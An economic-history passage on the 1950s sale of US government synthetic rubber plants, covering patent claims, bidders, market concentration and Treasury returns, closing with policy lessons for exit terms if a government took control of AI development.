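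The commission rejected General Tire's bid for its GR-S plant as too low. Congress then passed separate laws to sell plants at Baytown, Institute in West Virginia, and Louisville. It passed the Institute law in August 1955 and the Louisville law the following March. The Baytown law probably covered the GR-S plant General Tire had bid for, because Humble had already bought the Baytown butadiene plant in the main sale.

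### Why the operators faced so few rivals

Solo blamed the government's handling of patents for much of this. During and after the war, companies built their own patented processes into publicly owned plants, and they added more whenever a plant expanded or replaced its equipment. Any other buyer would have acquired machinery useful mainly for running a rival's process, and would have owed that rival a fee of unknown size.

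When the commission asked what rights the companies would assert, Jersey Standard listed 272 patents, 163 of them for butyl. Phillips listed 21 and also claimed payment for trade secrets. It wanted fees from the plant it had designed and from the buyers of the butadiene plants at Port Neches and Houston, for which it had supplied some of the equipment designs.

The commission passed these claims on to bidders without judging them. It also sent out a large collection of the wartime agreements, with a notice that it "does not interpret any agreements". Steelman had wanted to give bidders a maximum royalty figure, but they had to guess it. The wartime rate for a new licensee selling butadiene privately was three-eighths of a cent a pound, less than 4 percent of the 1945 cost of making butadiene from petroleum. A bidder might have accepted a charge of that size if anyone had been able to confirm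 it. Solo describes a period of "struggle, controversy and negotiation" after the sale, as the new owners settled the claims under threat of lawsuits.

He thought the government could have avoided this by standardizing the plants, or by letting operators install a new process only after settling who owned it. He anticipated the objection that such rules would have held back the technology, and answered that it had stagnated anyway. He overstated the stagnation, since cold rubber and oil extension greatly improved GR-S while the government owned the plants. Strict rules might have delayed both improvements.

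The bidding suggests that patents only partly explain which plants attracted bidders. Six companies wanted the Houston plant despite Phillips's patent claims. Ten outsiders bid for the one remaining styrene plant, although Dow, Shell and Jersey Standard all claimed styrene patents. Yet Shell was the only outsider to bid for a GR-S plant, even though the basic Buna S patents were free to participants in the program.

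The customers are a better explanation for GR-S. A chemical company that bought a butadiene plant could sell to several rubber makers, and the commission expected other industries to find uses for butadiene too. GR-S went mostly to tire companies, which were buying GR-S plants of their own. An oil company had little reason to buy a butadiene plant beside a competitor's refinery, because it would depend on that refinery for raw material. The one exception was Standard Oil of California's bid for the Torrance plant, which had run in tandem with the plant the company operated.

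None of this explains why Goodyear, which had the know-how, the money and the customers, did not bid for a GR-S plant that Firestone ran. Solo would not rule out a secret understanding among the companies, though he had no direct evidence of one. Each company may instead have expected a bidding contest to raise the price of the plant it ran.

### Competition after the sale

A few companies did move into new parts of the industry. Shell added GR-S to its butadiene business, and Food Machinery & Chemical entered butadiene. Copolymer Corporation, the smaller rubber companies' cooperative, bought the Baton Rouge butadiene plant unopposed.

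Overall, the new industry had the same structure as the industries that bought it. Solo writes that a few dominant companies held most of it, and that butyl was a monopoly of Jersey Standard and its licensees. Through joint ventures with oil companies, Goodrich and United States Rubber now had a stake in butadiene as well as GR-S and tires. Steelman's plan would probably have required the president's permission for such combined holdings.

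The attorney general approved the sales, which surprised Solo. Stanley Barnes, who headed the Justice Department's Antitrust Division, later told a Senate committee that the operators had always been the most likely buyers because of their experience and their nearby refineries. That may have been true, but the government had created much of their advantage by leaving the same companies in charge of the plants for over a decade.

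The sale law left the antitrust laws in force against the buyers, so the Justice Department could still sue any buyer that abused its position. Solo also conceded that the owners were "vigorous firms" in vigorous industries. He was writing only a few years after the sale, too early to tell whether their rivalry would last.

No private buyer wanted Canada's wartime plant at Sarnia, which could make about 45,000 long tons of rubber in 1946, so the government turned it into Polymer Corporation. The government chose a president, who picked the directors, and the company took over from its wartime contractors by 1951. It found its own markets, sold by-products and paid dividends to the Treasury. Solo thought the United States could have done the same with part of its industry and later sold shares on the stock exchange, where investors would not have needed to know how to make rubber. He did not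 recommend this for the whole industry because he thought a single company would have been too powerful.

### Who gained

The Treasury gained less than the commission's account implies. The commission reported that its prices came to about 99 percent of the plants' replacement cost, but it had first reduced that cost for depreciation and obsolescence. Even the $350 million asking price was only about 64 percent of the roughly $550 million the government had spent on those plants, and with so few bidders, the final total was probably lower. Solo did not think he could judge whether the prices were fair. The commission always sold to the highest bidder, but that is weak evidence of a fair price for a plant with only one bidder.

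Operating profits could not have made up much of the difference, since the government set prices to cover its costs. Rubber users benefited from those prices until 1955 and from the plants' postwar output, which Truman credited with preventing a serious world shortage. But the law required some users to use synthetic rubber, and they bore the cost when production became expensive.

The operating companies gained the most. For years they had collected fees and trained their engineers at the plants without risking their own capital in them. They then bought the working plants, often with no rival bidders. The country would have had little synthetic rubber without these companies, but the government had not charged them for the advantage of running the plants first.

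The contracts gave national security weaker protection. For ten years, they required buyers to restore equivalent capacity within 180 days if the government asked, but allowed more time if buyers could not find materials or workers. Solo pointed out that both would be scarce in the kind of crisis that would lead the government to ask.

### Exit terms for AI

A government that took control of AI companies' work in an emergency would first need to settle how that control would end. The rubber agreements mentioned postwar buyers but left the price of a license to a later negotiation, in which the owners had nothing to lose by waiting. An AI agreement should name an arbitrator and the companies that may use shared methods afterwards, and cap what those companies can be charged. Companies would be most willing to accept such terms when they wanted something from the government, such as electricity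 or an antitrust waiver.

It should also cover what a company adds to public property. A contractor in a government data center could build the training system around its own software, so that no rival could take over. Officials could let it install such software only if the price to the next operator is fixed beforehand. They would need a quick way to approve exceptions, or the rule might keep out better tools.

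An expiry date on government control of AI would help but might not be enough. The Korean War began one day after Truman extended the Rubber Act, and Congress extended it again in 1952. A new emergency could similarly prolong control of AI. A butadiene plant was still worth buying after twelve years, but a leading AI model can lose most of its value within months, so a government that waited ten years to return an AI industry would have mostly buildings and power lines to sell.

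Sharing know-how in an AI project would partly resemble the rubber program, where the tire companies could not take back the compounding formulas they had shared. An AI agreement would therefore have to pay companies when they disclose a method, not when the project ends.

Only one buyer could own the Houston plant, but every member of a joint AI project could leave with a copy of the same model. Distributing copies might prevent the concentration that followed the rubber sale. It would be reckless, however, if the model were very good at breaking into computer networks, and the government might then want to keep the only copy or destroy them all. No one had to consider whether a butadiene plant was too dangerous to sell. The agreement would need to specify who decides what happens to the model and who checks that companies have deleted their copies.

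Shared data raises a problem that the rubber program did not have. A plant used up its butadiene, but a model can retain information from the records that companies or agencies contributed to its training, and returning the files would not remove it. Contributors would have to agree beforehand whether they could keep a model trained on the pooled data or would have to train a new one without it. They would also need a rule about using the shared model's answers to train private models, since this could transfer much of its ability out of the project without anyone copying the model.

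A government could reserve the right to use part of a data center again in a crisis, and this exit term might be easier for AI than it was for rubber. If the company still ran the data center, it could switch the chips and staff there to public work far faster than anyone could rebuild a GR-S plant, although it would need to know in advance which customers would lose service.
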